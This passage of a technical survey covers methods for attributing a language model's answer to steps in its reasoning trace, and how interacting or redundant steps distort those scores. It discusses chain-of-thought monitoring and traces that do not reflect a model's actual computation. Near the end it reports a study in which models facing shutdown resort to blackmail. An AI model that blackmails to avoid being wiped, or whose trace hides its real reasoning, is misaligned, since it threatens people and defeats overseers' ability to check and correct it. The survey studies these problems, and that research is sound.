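# Attributing a model's answer to its reasoning steps when the steps interact

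## Reasoning steps, credit for an answer, and why steps interact

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. For a mathematics problem, it may contain a plan, some calculations, a doubt about one of them, a second attempt and a restatement of the result. Attributing the answer to this text means giving each part a number that measures how much the answer depends on that part. These numbers are easy to define when every part contributes on its own, but hard to define when two parts work only together or when one part repeats another.

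A model builds its trace one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. In each cycle it reads the question and everything written so far, then adds one token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word before each reset. Like the words on the board, the tokens are all that carries over from one cycle to the next. (Implementations do cache internal states, but the cache holds only what the model would recompute from the same tokens.) So an early sentence can affect every later one, and it can affect the answer both directly and through the sentences it led to. The trace leaves out the computation within each cycle, just as the board leaves out whatever you worked out in your head before writing each word.

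The usual unit of credit is the sentence, because tokens are too small to be useful. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several operations. They studied 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote on hard mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens per trace. In the rest of this report, a step means one unit of credit, usually a sentence.

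### What the scores are for

One use is auditing a particular answer. If a model recommends a treatment or reads a contract, the person responsible may want to know which statements in the trace the answer depends on. Many researchers already assume that the trace shows this. Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, looked at 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that about 21.7% use the trace in a pipeline or safety argument that would fail if the trace did not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

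Developers also monitor traces for signs of harmful plans. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for this to work, including that the text matches the computation the model performed. That condition is getting harder to rely on. OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors and can complete far more tasks without a trace. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though its trace remains legible. Whether or not a monitor flags anything, its result is more reliable if somebody can check whether the sentences in the trace affected what the model did.

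The most practical reason to score reasoning steps is to save compute, since long traces use a lot of it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used step scores to train models to write shorter traces, and cut average length by up to 62% while accuracy rose. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the probability of the final answer often jumps at a single step, on average near the middle of the trace, and then barely changes. Stopping at that step shortened traces by up to 55%.

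### Three things "this step matters" can mean

A reasoning step can matter in three senses. The answer may depend on the step's text, so that the model would answer differently if the sentence were missing or different. The model may have done necessary work while writing the step. Or a careful reader may consider the step logically necessary to the argument. All three are reasonable senses of a step "carrying" the computation, but experiments show that a step can matter in one sense and not in another.

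Readers are poor judges of what a model's text depends on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from traces on simple arithmetic problems and recorded which removals changed a given later sentence. They then asked 80 people to pick, from four candidates, the one sentence whose removal had this effect. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one item, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". Removing a remark about breaking the problem down step by step changed it, but removing the sentence that stated the length of a sprint did not.

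That experiment concerns influence on later sentences. For influence on the answer, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two steps from one geometry trace that read alike. The first raises the possibility of an error in the problem setup, and the second raises the possibility of an error in the coordinates of point A. The first did not change the probability of the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it uncovered a sign error. Language models judging the text were better than a simple baseline at finding such steps, but much less accurate than the noise in the measurements would allow.

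It is harder to separate dependence on the text from work done while writing. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) put errors into the last third of worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. A 3-billion-parameter model that read these solutions lost 76 points of accuracy. When Garcia first deleted the closing line that states the answer, but left all the reasoning in place, the same errors lowered accuracy by 4 points. The large drop therefore came mostly from the model copying a stated answer, and is little evidence of where the answer was worked out. A stated answer has less influence on larger models, and had almost none on a 32-billion-parameter model. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) makes a related point about definitions, noting that a lone sentence giving the answer would count as sufficient for it, although no model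 could have begun a hard problem with that sentence.

Conversely, a model can do necessary computation at positions where the text contains nothing about the problem. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two large models rows of dots or counting numbers in place of reasoning and found that accuracy rose. They also decoded the intermediate values of the calculation from the models' internal states at those positions.

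Most attribution methods measure how much the answer depends on the text of the reasoning, because experimenters can easily change text. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) describe their aim as "behavioral rather than mechanistic" in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*. We need separate evidence to know whether a behavioural score also reflects the model's computation.

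### Coalitions, value and leaving one step out

The vocabulary for scoring steps comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group of players earns together. Here the players are the steps, and a coalition is a set of steps that we keep while the others are absent. Chowdhury and Manocha keep the remaining steps in their original order, the natural choice for text. The baseline is whatever replaces an absent step. It can vary, but for now we delete absent steps without replacing them.

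A value function v assigns a number to each coalition S of steps. A common choice for v(S) is the probability that the model produces its original answer when given only the question and the steps in S. If N is the full set of steps, v(N) is the value of the whole trace, and v(∅) is the value when the model has only the question.

The simplest score that one can build from v is the leave-one-out score. For step i it is

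v(N) − v(N without i),

the value lost when we remove that step from the full trace and keep the rest. Chowdhury and Manocha use the same quantity with a loss in place of a value, so that their score is the rise in loss after the deletion. If steps do not interact, meaning that each adds a fixed amount to v whatever else is present, the leave-one-out score recovers exactly that amount, and the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). Two steps are enough to break this.

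| Steps kept | v when the answer needs both | v when either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| step 1 | 0 | 1 |
| step 2 | 0 | 1 |
| steps 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Leave-one-out scores** | **1 and 1** | **0 and 0** |

When the answer needs both steps, the answer is lost if either one is removed, so each step gets the full credit of 1. The scores sum to 2, although the whole trace is worth only 1. This is synergy, an effect the steps have together but not separately. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, illustrate it with a problem whose answer is 3x + 2y. One step works out 3x and the next 2y, so neither gives the answer alone.

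When two steps are redundant, meaning either one suffices, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there. Both steps get 0 credit, even though the trace is worth 1. Adding more copies doesn't help. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three AI agents that all return the same perfect answer, so any non-empty group of them is worth 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the value at 14, so all three score zero. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which deals with credit among several sampled solutions, calls this effect "mutual masking".

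Redundancy between real steps is often partial. In another of Halder and colleagues' examples one step computes x/2 and the next takes three fifths of it, so the second step repeats the first and also adds something new. (Their measures are statistical and describe how much steps tell us about the answer across many problems; a value function describes what happens to one trace under deletion. The words carry over, the numbers do not.)

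Interaction between steps seems to be common in practice. Across six benchmarks, Chowdhury and Manocha could remove 46% of steps on average by deleting them one after another, and the original answer stayed the same in 86% of cases. Some of those steps surely had no effect and others duplicated work done elsewhere, but the total does not separate the two. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They measured each step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps slightly altered. The two effects could differ for the same step. Interaction here means only that a step's influence depends on the other steps.

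### A running example

A three-step problem has both kinds of interaction at once. A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 45 pupils. How many pencils remain? The model writes:

1. The school starts with 14 × 12 = 168 pencils.
2. The pupils receive 45 × 3 = 135 pencils.
3. So 135 pencils go to the pupils.

The model then answers 33. Step 1 sets up a quantity, step 2 computes an intermediate result, and step 3 restates that result. Suppose the model is weak and can do one arithmetic operation without writing it down, but not two. The value of each coalition of steps follows from what the model still has to work out before it can answer.

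| Coalition S | Operations left | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 × 12, 45 × 3, subtraction | 0 |
| {1} | 45 × 3, subtraction | 0 |
| {2} | 14 × 12, subtraction | 0 |
| {3} | 14 × 12, subtraction | 0 |
| {1, 2} | subtraction | 1 |
| {1, 3} | subtraction | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 14 × 12, subtraction | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | subtraction | 1 |

The answer needs step 1 and at least one of steps 2 and 3. The leave-one-out scores are:

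- step 1: v({1, 2, 3}) − v({2, 3}) = 1 − 0 = 1
- step 2: v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 3}) = 1 − 1 = 0
- step 3: v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2}) = 1 − 1 = 0

Unlike the scores in the two-step cases, these sum to 1, the value of the full trace, but only because two errors cancel. Step 1 gets all the credit for a result it can produce only with help from step 2 or step 3, and those two steps get none. Anyone who shortened the trace by deleting the steps that scored 0 would be left with {1}, whose value is 0.

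The example also shows that the table alone cannot settle all three senses of "matters". A reader would keep step 2 and call step 3 superfluous. The model did the multiplication while writing step 2 and only copied the result in step 3. Yet swapping the labels of the two steps changes no value in the table, so these eight numbers alone give no basis for scoring step 2 above step 3. Li and colleagues raise the same difficulty for deletion tests in general, since the remaining steps may still carry information that the deleted step supplied.

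These values depend on the model as well as the trace. A stronger model would do all three operations unaided, so for the same trace, every row of the table would be 1 and every leave-one-out score would be 0. Garcia therefore asks experimenters to check first that the model does worse with the question alone than with the trace.

Leave-one-out scoring goes wrong here because it uses only the full trace and the three coalitions with one step missing. It leaves out {1}, the row that shows that steps 2 and 3 matter as a pair. In a trace of 144 steps, it would use 145 of the 2^144 coalitions. The Shapley value uses every row because it averages a step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be added.

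## Methods that test one step at a time

Most published methods for scoring reasoning steps intervene on one step at a time and record the effect. They differ in what they do to the step and what they record, and those choices can change how the steps rank even when the steps don't interact.

Bogdan and colleagues ran several such methods on the same traces in *Thought Anchors*, which makes the methods' results easy to compare. They gave a model 1,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, ten times each, and picked ten hard problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, for a total of 20. They chose problems like these because the answer isn't settled when the model starts writing, so a sentence in the trace could change it.

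### Forced answers and rollouts

The simpler of their two measures on the answer, forced-answer importance, cuts the model off. After each sentence, the experimenters append a prompt such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and sample 100 immediate answers. The importance of sentence i is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of answers just before the sentence and the distribution just after it. For two distributions P and Q over possible answers a, this is

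D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)].

It is zero when P and Q are the same, and it grows when P gives weight to answers that Q makes unlikely.

Forced answers compare the coalition of the first i − 1 steps with the coalition of the first i steps. The change in v is step i's marginal contribution, the change when one step joins a given coalition, but only for the order in which the model wrote the steps. In the pencil problem, v is 0 with no steps, 0 after step 1, 1 after step 2 and 1 after step 3, so step 2 gets all the credit. Leave-one-out scoring gave all of it to step 1. With forced answers, the later step gets the credit when two steps work only together, and the earlier step gets it when one repeats the other.

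Counterfactual importance uses rollouts, which are sampled continuations of the trace from a chosen point to a final answer. For a sentence S, the procedure has four parts:

1. Restart the model 100 times from just before S. Each time it writes some substitute sentence T, then the rest of the trace and an answer.
2. Restart it 100 times from just after S, and collect those answers too.
3. Throw out the rollouts from part 1 in which T means much the same as S.
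4. Compute the KL divergence between the answers that remain from part 1 and the answers from part 2.

To compare meanings for the filter in part 3, Bogdan and colleagues convert each sentence into a vector with a small embedding model. They keep a rollout only if the cosine similarity between S and T is below 0.8, the median in their data. Without the filter, a sentence could look unimportant just because the model kept rephrasing it.

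The two measures rank sentences very differently. Sentences that carry out a calculation score highest with forced answers but low on counterfactual importance, which is highest for sentences that make a plan or that express doubt and backtrack.

One of the traces shows why. The question asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it suggests converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls over sentences 6 to 12 and jumps at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this jump, because the model has not yet done the conversion and cannot answer correctly without it. They change later, once the calculations are written out. Resampling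 one of those calculations changes little, because a model that has decided to convert to decimal will work out the powers of 16 in almost any rollout.

Both rankings are valid. Forced answers measure what the model can answer immediately from the text so far, and rollouts measure where the trace could have gone differently. Rollouts are needed to explain why the model took a particular approach, while forced answers are better for finding which text the model took its answer from.

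Rollouts don't remove the problem of redundancy, though. If we stop the model from writing 14 × 12 = 168 as its first step in the pencil problem, it will probably do that multiplication a sentence or two later and still answer 33. The same goes for 45 × 3, so all three steps could score close to zero even though the model needs the trace. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with sentences that have several independent sufficient causes. They also warn that the estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten substitutes pass the filter. This is most likely to happen with calculations, since the model tends to rewrite them in nearly the same words.

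### Looking at attention

Two further methods in *Thought Anchors* use the model's internals. When a language model processes a token, its attention heads assign weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over pairs of sentences at least four sentences apart and looked for heads whose attention is concentrated on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. The 16 most extreme receiver heads tend to concentrate on the same sentences (mean correlation 0.60, against 0.45 for randomly chosen heads), and they attend more to sentences that plan, express doubt or check than to sentences that calculate.

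Attention to a sentence does not prove that the sentence had an effect. To test whether the heads matter, the researchers switched some of them off. Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy on a set of problems from 64% to 28% when the 512 were receiver heads, and to 37% when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads off, the two conditions were close, at 49% and 53%. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the test doesn't show whether the particular sentences they attend to matter. A sentence's position in the trace also affects its score, because later sentences compete with more earlier text for attention.

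Attention suppression tests a step more directly by leaving the text unchanged but blocking all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head. Experimenters then measure how much the model's predictions change for each token of each later sentence, again with KL divergence. This is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas rollouts also include effects that pass through the sentences in between. The drawback is that the model was never trained with attention blocked in this way.

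Redundancy can hide an effect here, as it does under deletion. In the base-16 trace, the model arrives at 419,430 in sentence 32, restates it in sentence 33, and repeats the entire conversion in sentences 50 to 58. Blocking sentence 32 leaves the number available in several other places.

The methods agree only weakly with one another. The table gives the average rank correlation within a trace. "Rollouts" means a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the answer.

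| Methods compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver heads and rollouts | 0.22 |
| Suppression and rollouts | 0.20 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 |

Bogdan and colleagues regard the correlation between suppression and rollouts as substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things and the rollouts are noisy. They call the correlation between receiver heads and rollouts weak to moderate. Suppression and rollouts correlate positively in 19 of the 20 traces, and their correlation rises to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should dominate. Still, a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, so two methods are unlikely to pick the same ten sentences as most important.

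### AttriCoT: a linear model of deletions

Rollouts are expensive, since 100 of them at each of 144 sentences comes to more than 14,000 continuations of a single trace. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT that generates no new text. They split the question, the trace and the final answer into units, mostly paragraphs. For each unit t that the model wrote, they assume a linear structural equation, a formula for how its probability depends on what came before:

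log-probability of unit t = γ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise.

Each x is 1 if the corresponding earlier unit is present and 0 if absent. Its coefficient β is that unit's importance for unit t.

To estimate the coefficients, Wei and colleagues delete each unit in turn, run the shortened text through the model once, and record the average log-probability per token of each later unit. They then fit a linear regression to these measurements. Because each pass measures all later units, the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units, not its square.

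In the default version, the regression adds no information beyond the deletions. It has one coefficient for each earlier unit and a constant, and the single deletions and the full text determine these exactly. Each coefficient equals the log-probability of a later unit given the full text minus its log-probability with that one earlier unit deleted, which is the leave-one-out score. A second version, AttriCoT-2x, doubles the data by also deleting randomly chosen pairs of units, so the regression has to fit more data points than it has coefficients.

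Wei and colleagues judge the methods by deletion curves. They remove the top-ranked earlier units one after another, up to 20% of them, and plot how far the log-probability of the later unit falls. A larger area under the curve means that the ranking found units that matter more. These are the areas on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for four reasoning models:

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
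|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single deletions | 231.00 | 216.70 | 138.64 | 166.59 |
| AttriCoT-2x, with pairs | 232.39 | 218.55 | 139.73 | 168.03 |
| Single deletions scored by KL | 195.61 | 181.82 | 123.42 | 161.28 |
| Best result from asking a language model to rank the units | 135.79 | 153.51 | 62.06 | 72.06 |

The third row adapts the sentence-to-sentence method from *Thought Anchors*. AttriCoT beats it for all four models, partly because the curve measures the fall in a unit's log-probability, which is also what AttriCoT ranks by. The adapted method ranks by KL divergence, which counts any change in the model's predictions, including changes that make the unit more likely. AttriCoT's lead over the last row is much larger, which fits the earlier finding that readers of a trace are poor judges of what the model's text depends on.

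### Why pair deletions barely help

The pair deletions raised the area for DS-Llama-8B from 231.00 to 232.39. On MATH-500, a sample of harder problems, the area for the same model fell from 265.53 to 265.50. The linear equation has no interaction term, whatever data we fit it to, so these small changes don't show that pairs of steps rarely interact.

This is because the equation treats the effect of deleting two units as the sum of their separate effects. In the pencil problem, when step 1 is kept, either step 2 or step 3 is enough, so deleting one of them has no effect, but deleting both lowers the value by 1. In a different problem, the answer needs both steps. The table shows the true values and the best linear fit (by least squares, over all four combinations) for each problem.

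| Steps present | Either suffices: true | Either suffices: fitted | Both needed: true | Both needed: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| one of them | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Both coefficients are 0.5 in each case, so redundancy and synergy produce identical importance scores even though they are opposites. The difference appears in the constant and in the errors of the fit. The equation would need a term for the pair, β₂₃x₂x₃, to separate them. Its coefficient would be −1 when either step suffices and +1 when the answer needs both.

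Pair deletions can still improve the individual scores. If we fit the linear equation to the full pencil trace together with the three single deletions and the three pair deletions, steps 1, 2 and 3 score 0.875, 0.375 and 0.375. Single deletions alone gave 1, 0 and 0. The new scores are more useful for deciding which steps to keep, since steps 2 and 3 no longer look useless. But they still don't show that one of those two steps can replace the other.

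The improvement should be smaller in a long trace, because AttriCoT-2x samples only as many pairs as there are units. With 100 units, it samples 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or about 2%. Most redundant pairs will never be deleted together, so their members keep scores near zero, stay out of the top 20%, and don't affect the start of the deletion curve.

The small gain therefore shows that a few pair deletions hardly change the ranking a linear model produces, but it doesn't show how much the steps interact. A better test on the same data would measure how accurately the single-deletion scores predict the loss from deleting a pair, or add pair terms and check whether the fit improves. Wei and colleagues list the limited expressiveness of linear equations as one weakness of their method, and mention that Boolean combinations of present and absent units could replace the equations.

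### When almost no single deletion matters

If redundancy is common, deleting steps one at a time should usually leave the answer unchanged. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. They took correct traces from four reasoning models, split them at paragraph breaks and at words such as "So" and "Wait", and deleted one step at a time. The answer changed in 80 of 8,507 deletions (0.9%) on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) on GSM8K. The highest rate for any model on either benchmark was 8.9%. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 62 of the 80 changes on MATH-500, and the rate for the other three models was about 0.2%.

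Zhai and colleagues specify that the steps are individually dispensable. This does not mean that 90% of a trace could be deleted at once, just as steps 2 and 3 of the pencil problem cannot both be deleted.

Some steps are dispensable not because they repeat earlier reasoning but because the trace states its answer later. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the last 5% of each trace from the model QwQ-32B, a judge could still recover the correct answer every time, so the ending must usually contain the answer or something close to it. Any single deletion earlier in such a trace is unlikely to matter. Other steps may be dispensable because the problems are too easy. For six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, at least half of the traces gave the correct answer when the model stopped after its first step. In some of these tests the judge was a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, so those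 results show what another reader can extract from the text.

Some steps also just repeat earlier ones. On one algebra problem, DeepSeek-R1 reached its conclusion in the first of 86 steps and then derived it again in a dozen ways.

The experiments in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* controlled for easy problems and stated answers. The researchers kept only problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning. They removed any step that gave the answer by itself, and cut everything after the point where the trace was sufficient. They then deleted steps one after another for as long as the model still answered correctly and the remaining text stayed plausible. Their best method left between 18% and 31% of the steps. Zhai and colleagues used different models and problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but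 they are consistent with the idea that a model can do without nearly any single step and still needs a fair number of them together.

### Counting routes from necessity rates

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models on up to six tasks. They measured a necessity rate, the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and a sufficiency rate, the share of sentences that recover the answer when shown alone. GPT-5.4 had a necessity rate of 0.1% when deciding whether a film review was positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty take low necessity rates as evidence that the reasoning is decorative, and they argue against the redundancy explanation.

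The argument supposes that a model has k independent routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself. Deleting one step can break at most 1/k of the routes. Basu and Chakraborty infer that necessity is at most 1/k, so k is at most 1/necessity. They then conclude that GPT-5.4 would have to have at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a simple review, so they reject redundancy.

This reverses their own inequality. A necessity of 0.1% gives k ≤ 1,000, and two routes satisfy that perfectly well.

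A deeper problem is that the premise makes the necessity rate exactly zero whenever there are two or more routes. If every route suffices alone and the routes share no steps, breaking one leaves the others intact, and the answer stays the same. The share of routes that a deletion breaks is therefore different from the share of deletions that change the answer. The inequality is true, but it can't be used to infer how many routes there are.

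When a trace has only one route, its necessity rate depends on how much filler it contains. A trace with one essential step and nine filler steps has a rate of 10%, which the formula would convert to ten routes. The count is also wrong when routes overlap. The pencil problem has two routes, steps 1 and 2 or steps 1 and 3. Only deleting step 1 changes the answer, so the necessity rate is one third and the formula gives three routes. Basu and Chakraborty interpret MiniMax-M2.5's rate of 37% this way, as about three routes.

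The formula works if the model commits at random to one of k equally long routes and fails when a deletion hits that route. About 1/k of deletions would then change the answer. But the other routes would not replace the broken one, so this isn't redundancy in the sense that the argument is meant to refute.

GPT-5.4's steps may well be decorative on this task. One can find out by checking whether the model can answer without them, a comparison Basu and Chakraborty made for several models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate on film reviews without reasoning as with it, so redundancy isn't needed to explain its low necessity rate of 11%. Kimi-K2.5, by contrast, got 2% of school arithmetic problems right when told to answer directly and 96% with reasoning, yet only 1.4% of single deletions changed its answer. It needs a trace but rarely any particular sentence in it, as one would expect if its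 steps were redundant.

Even that case is hard to interpret. For 91% of Kimi-K2.5's sentences, the model recovered the answer when shown only the question and that sentence, yet few single sentences of an arithmetic solution contain enough information to determine the answer. The scoring took the last number in the reply, so the model may simply have solved the problem again from the question.

The opposite extreme, o4-mini's necessity rate of 88% on film reviews, also looks doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty take it as a sign of genuine reasoning, but the model's sufficiency rate was 1.6%. The task has only two possible answers and the review was in the prompt, so even a guess would match the original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6% suggests that many replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, and such failures would also raise the necessity rate.

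## What counts as a step, what replaces it, and what is scored

The value function v(S) depends on three choices by the experimenters as well as on the trace. They choose how to divide the trace into units, what to substitute for an absent unit, and what to measure after running the model on the edited trace. Each choice can change which steps look important and whether they seem to interact, so researchers have to make all three before they compute a Shapley value or an interaction index.

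### Units

Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasoning step. *TRACES* (2026), which labels steps to stop a model early, lists four ways to cut a trace: into tokens or sentences, into paragraphs, at special markers the model inserts, or wherever a model divides the text when asked. Paragraphs are the most common choice because many models leave a blank line between thoughts. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also cuts at blank lines, and notes that few studies have tested whether this is right. The main evidence for cutting there comes from PRM800K, a large set of solutions that people annotated step by step, where the breaks often fall where a reader would see a new subgoal.

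*Reasoning Jury* (2026) avoids asking a language model to divide the trace into steps, because the breaks fall in different places each time and the model may rewrite some of the text. Rewriting is the worse problem for attribution, since the scores would then describe a trace that the original model never wrote. *RREDCoT* (2026), a method for sharing out reward among the segments of a trace during training, first cuts at breaks such as newlines and then merges neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain about its next token. Cutting by uncertainty alone can mislead, because a model may be uncertain between two synonyms when the choice makes no difference to what follows.

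The size of the unit determines which interactions can appear at all. If we merge two steps of the pencil problem into one unit, the same text gives a different game:

| Units | Leave-one-out scores | How the units interact |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 and 3 can replace each other, and both need 1 |
| 1, 2+3 | 1, 1 | the answer needs both units |
| 1+2, 3 | 1, 0 | no interaction |

The second row also shows why we can't score a large unit by adding up the scores of its parts. Steps 2 and 3 each score 0, but they score 1 when removed together. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for single tokens and sums them to score a sentence. The sum need not equal the score the sentence would get as a single unit, although in the pencil problem the gap is smaller for Shapley values than for leave-one-out scores.

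Chowdhury and Manocha measured how much of a trace they could remove when they split it into units of different sizes. With sentences as units, the average trace had 12.8 units and they could remove 51% of them. The figures were 9.7 units and 46% for numbered steps, and 5.1 units and 33% for paragraphs. They take this as a sign that their result doesn't depend on the segmentation, because traces are compressible in all three cases. But some of the drop in the percentage comes from using larger units. A paragraph can be removed only if the model can do without everything in it, so a single essential sentence means that any filler in the same paragraph has to stay.

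Units can also be smaller than a sentence without being single tokens. In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) scored mathematical expressions in worked examples that they placed in the prompt, not in the model's own trace, and left all the surrounding words in place. They argue that an expression keeps its meaning across contexts and that expressions rarely duplicate each other. Those claims are reasonable for a short worked example, but less so for a trace like the base-16 one, where the model wrote the same figure several times.

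The best unit depends on the scoring method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which earlier parts of an agent's conversation an output depends on. When it scored text by average attention, sentences worked better than words, because attention tends to spike on punctuation and averaging over a sentence smooths out the spikes. Words worked better with AttnTrace, another scoring method, and on one benchmark they raised the share of true sources found by 0.28.

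### Deleting, blanking and altering a step

Deletion tests whether the model needs a piece of text. It takes little compute and is easy to describe, but it can leave a "so" that follows from nothing or a pronoun that refers to nothing. If the answer then changes, the broken text may be the cause rather than the missing information. If the answer stays the same, the model may have filled the gap itself, as the weak model in the pencil problem does whenever only one operation is missing.

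A blank keeps the step's place and marks the gap. Xin and colleagues took the expressions with the highest and lowest scores and either deleted them, replaced them with "...", gave them a wrong result (2 + 3 = 6), or swapped in a different calculation (4 + 7 = 11). In nearly all their tests, accuracy fell more when they changed the high-scoring expressions, but none of the changes reliably caused a large loss. This isn't very surprising, because the expressions were in examples that answered other questions, so a wrong sum never fed into the model's answer. A wrong sum in a model's own trace could feed directly into its answer. Brauer and colleagues found that some models calculate while reading dots, so dots aren't a neutral replacement either.

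Altering a step asks whether the answer follows the step's content. Zhao and colleagues add small random offsets to the numbers in a step, cut the trace off after it, and record the model's confidence in its original answer a. If s is the step, s′ its altered version and C the text before it, they compute

necessity = P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′),

where C′ is the earlier text with its numbers altered too. Their True-Thinking Score is the average of the two absolute values. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, and so did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative.

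A step can also score low because the model detects the error and corrects it. Some errors are easy to spot. In one of the paper's examples, the step checks a trigonometric identity, and the alteration changes 1/(cos x sin x) to 4/(cos x sin x) and cos² x to cos⁴ x. The numbers have barely changed, but the algebra is now invalid, and the earlier text has already derived the right answer. A model that ignores this step may be doing so because the step is wrong.

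Attention suppression tests whether later tokens take information directly from the step. Wei and colleagues tried a low-compute version that blocks attention in a single layer. On one model, its deletion-curve area was less than half that of their deletion method, though a deletion curve naturally favours scores that come from deletions.

### A ranking that two baselines reverse

These baselines can disagree about the order of two steps, even if everything else stays the same. Take the question of how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. The answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. Suppose a model writes two steps:

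- Step A: Some numbers are in both groups, so I have to subtract those.
- Step B: There are 50 even numbers.

Suppose also that this model can do the arithmetic in its head, often forgets about the overlap unless something reminds it, and trusts any figure it finds in its trace. The probability that it answers 67 might then look like this:

| Change to the trace | Probability after deletion | Probability after altering numbers |
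|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| step A | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| step B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Score of A** | **0.75** | **0** |
| **Score of B** | **0.05** | **0.85** |

When step A is removed, the model usually answers 83 because it counts the multiples of 6 twice. When step B is removed, the model recalculates that there are 50 even numbers. Step A contains no number to change, but if step B is changed to give 52 even numbers, the model copies that figure and answers 69.

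Deletion ranks A far above B, and alteration does the reverse. The deletion ranking is better for shortening a trace, and the alteration ranking is better for finding where a false statement would do the most damage.

### Text that the model might have written itself

Deleting, blanking out or altering a step produces text that the model would probably not have written. Resampling avoids this by letting the model write the replacement. But as Wei and colleagues point out, we then learn about the range of traces a model might produce, rather than the one particular trace we study with deletions.

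*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for resampling. In its main test, an AI system managing a company's email reads that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence.

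In one experiment, they inserted a sentence that might deter the model, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from a different model's traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. They call these edits off-policy because the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. For the on-policy version, they sampled the model's next sentence many times and picked one with the intended meaning.

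The off-policy sentences had small and inconsistent effects on how often the models chose blackmail. The resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar in a whistleblowing scenario and at randomly chosen positions. Insertions written by an AI agent that could see the probability the model assigned to each sentence still had smaller effects than the resampled sentences.

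Macar and colleagues also looked at the text immediately after each inserted sentence to see whether the model ignored it or changed its plan. They ran the same test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored / changed plan | Whistleblowing: ignored / changed plan | Mathematics: ignored / changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
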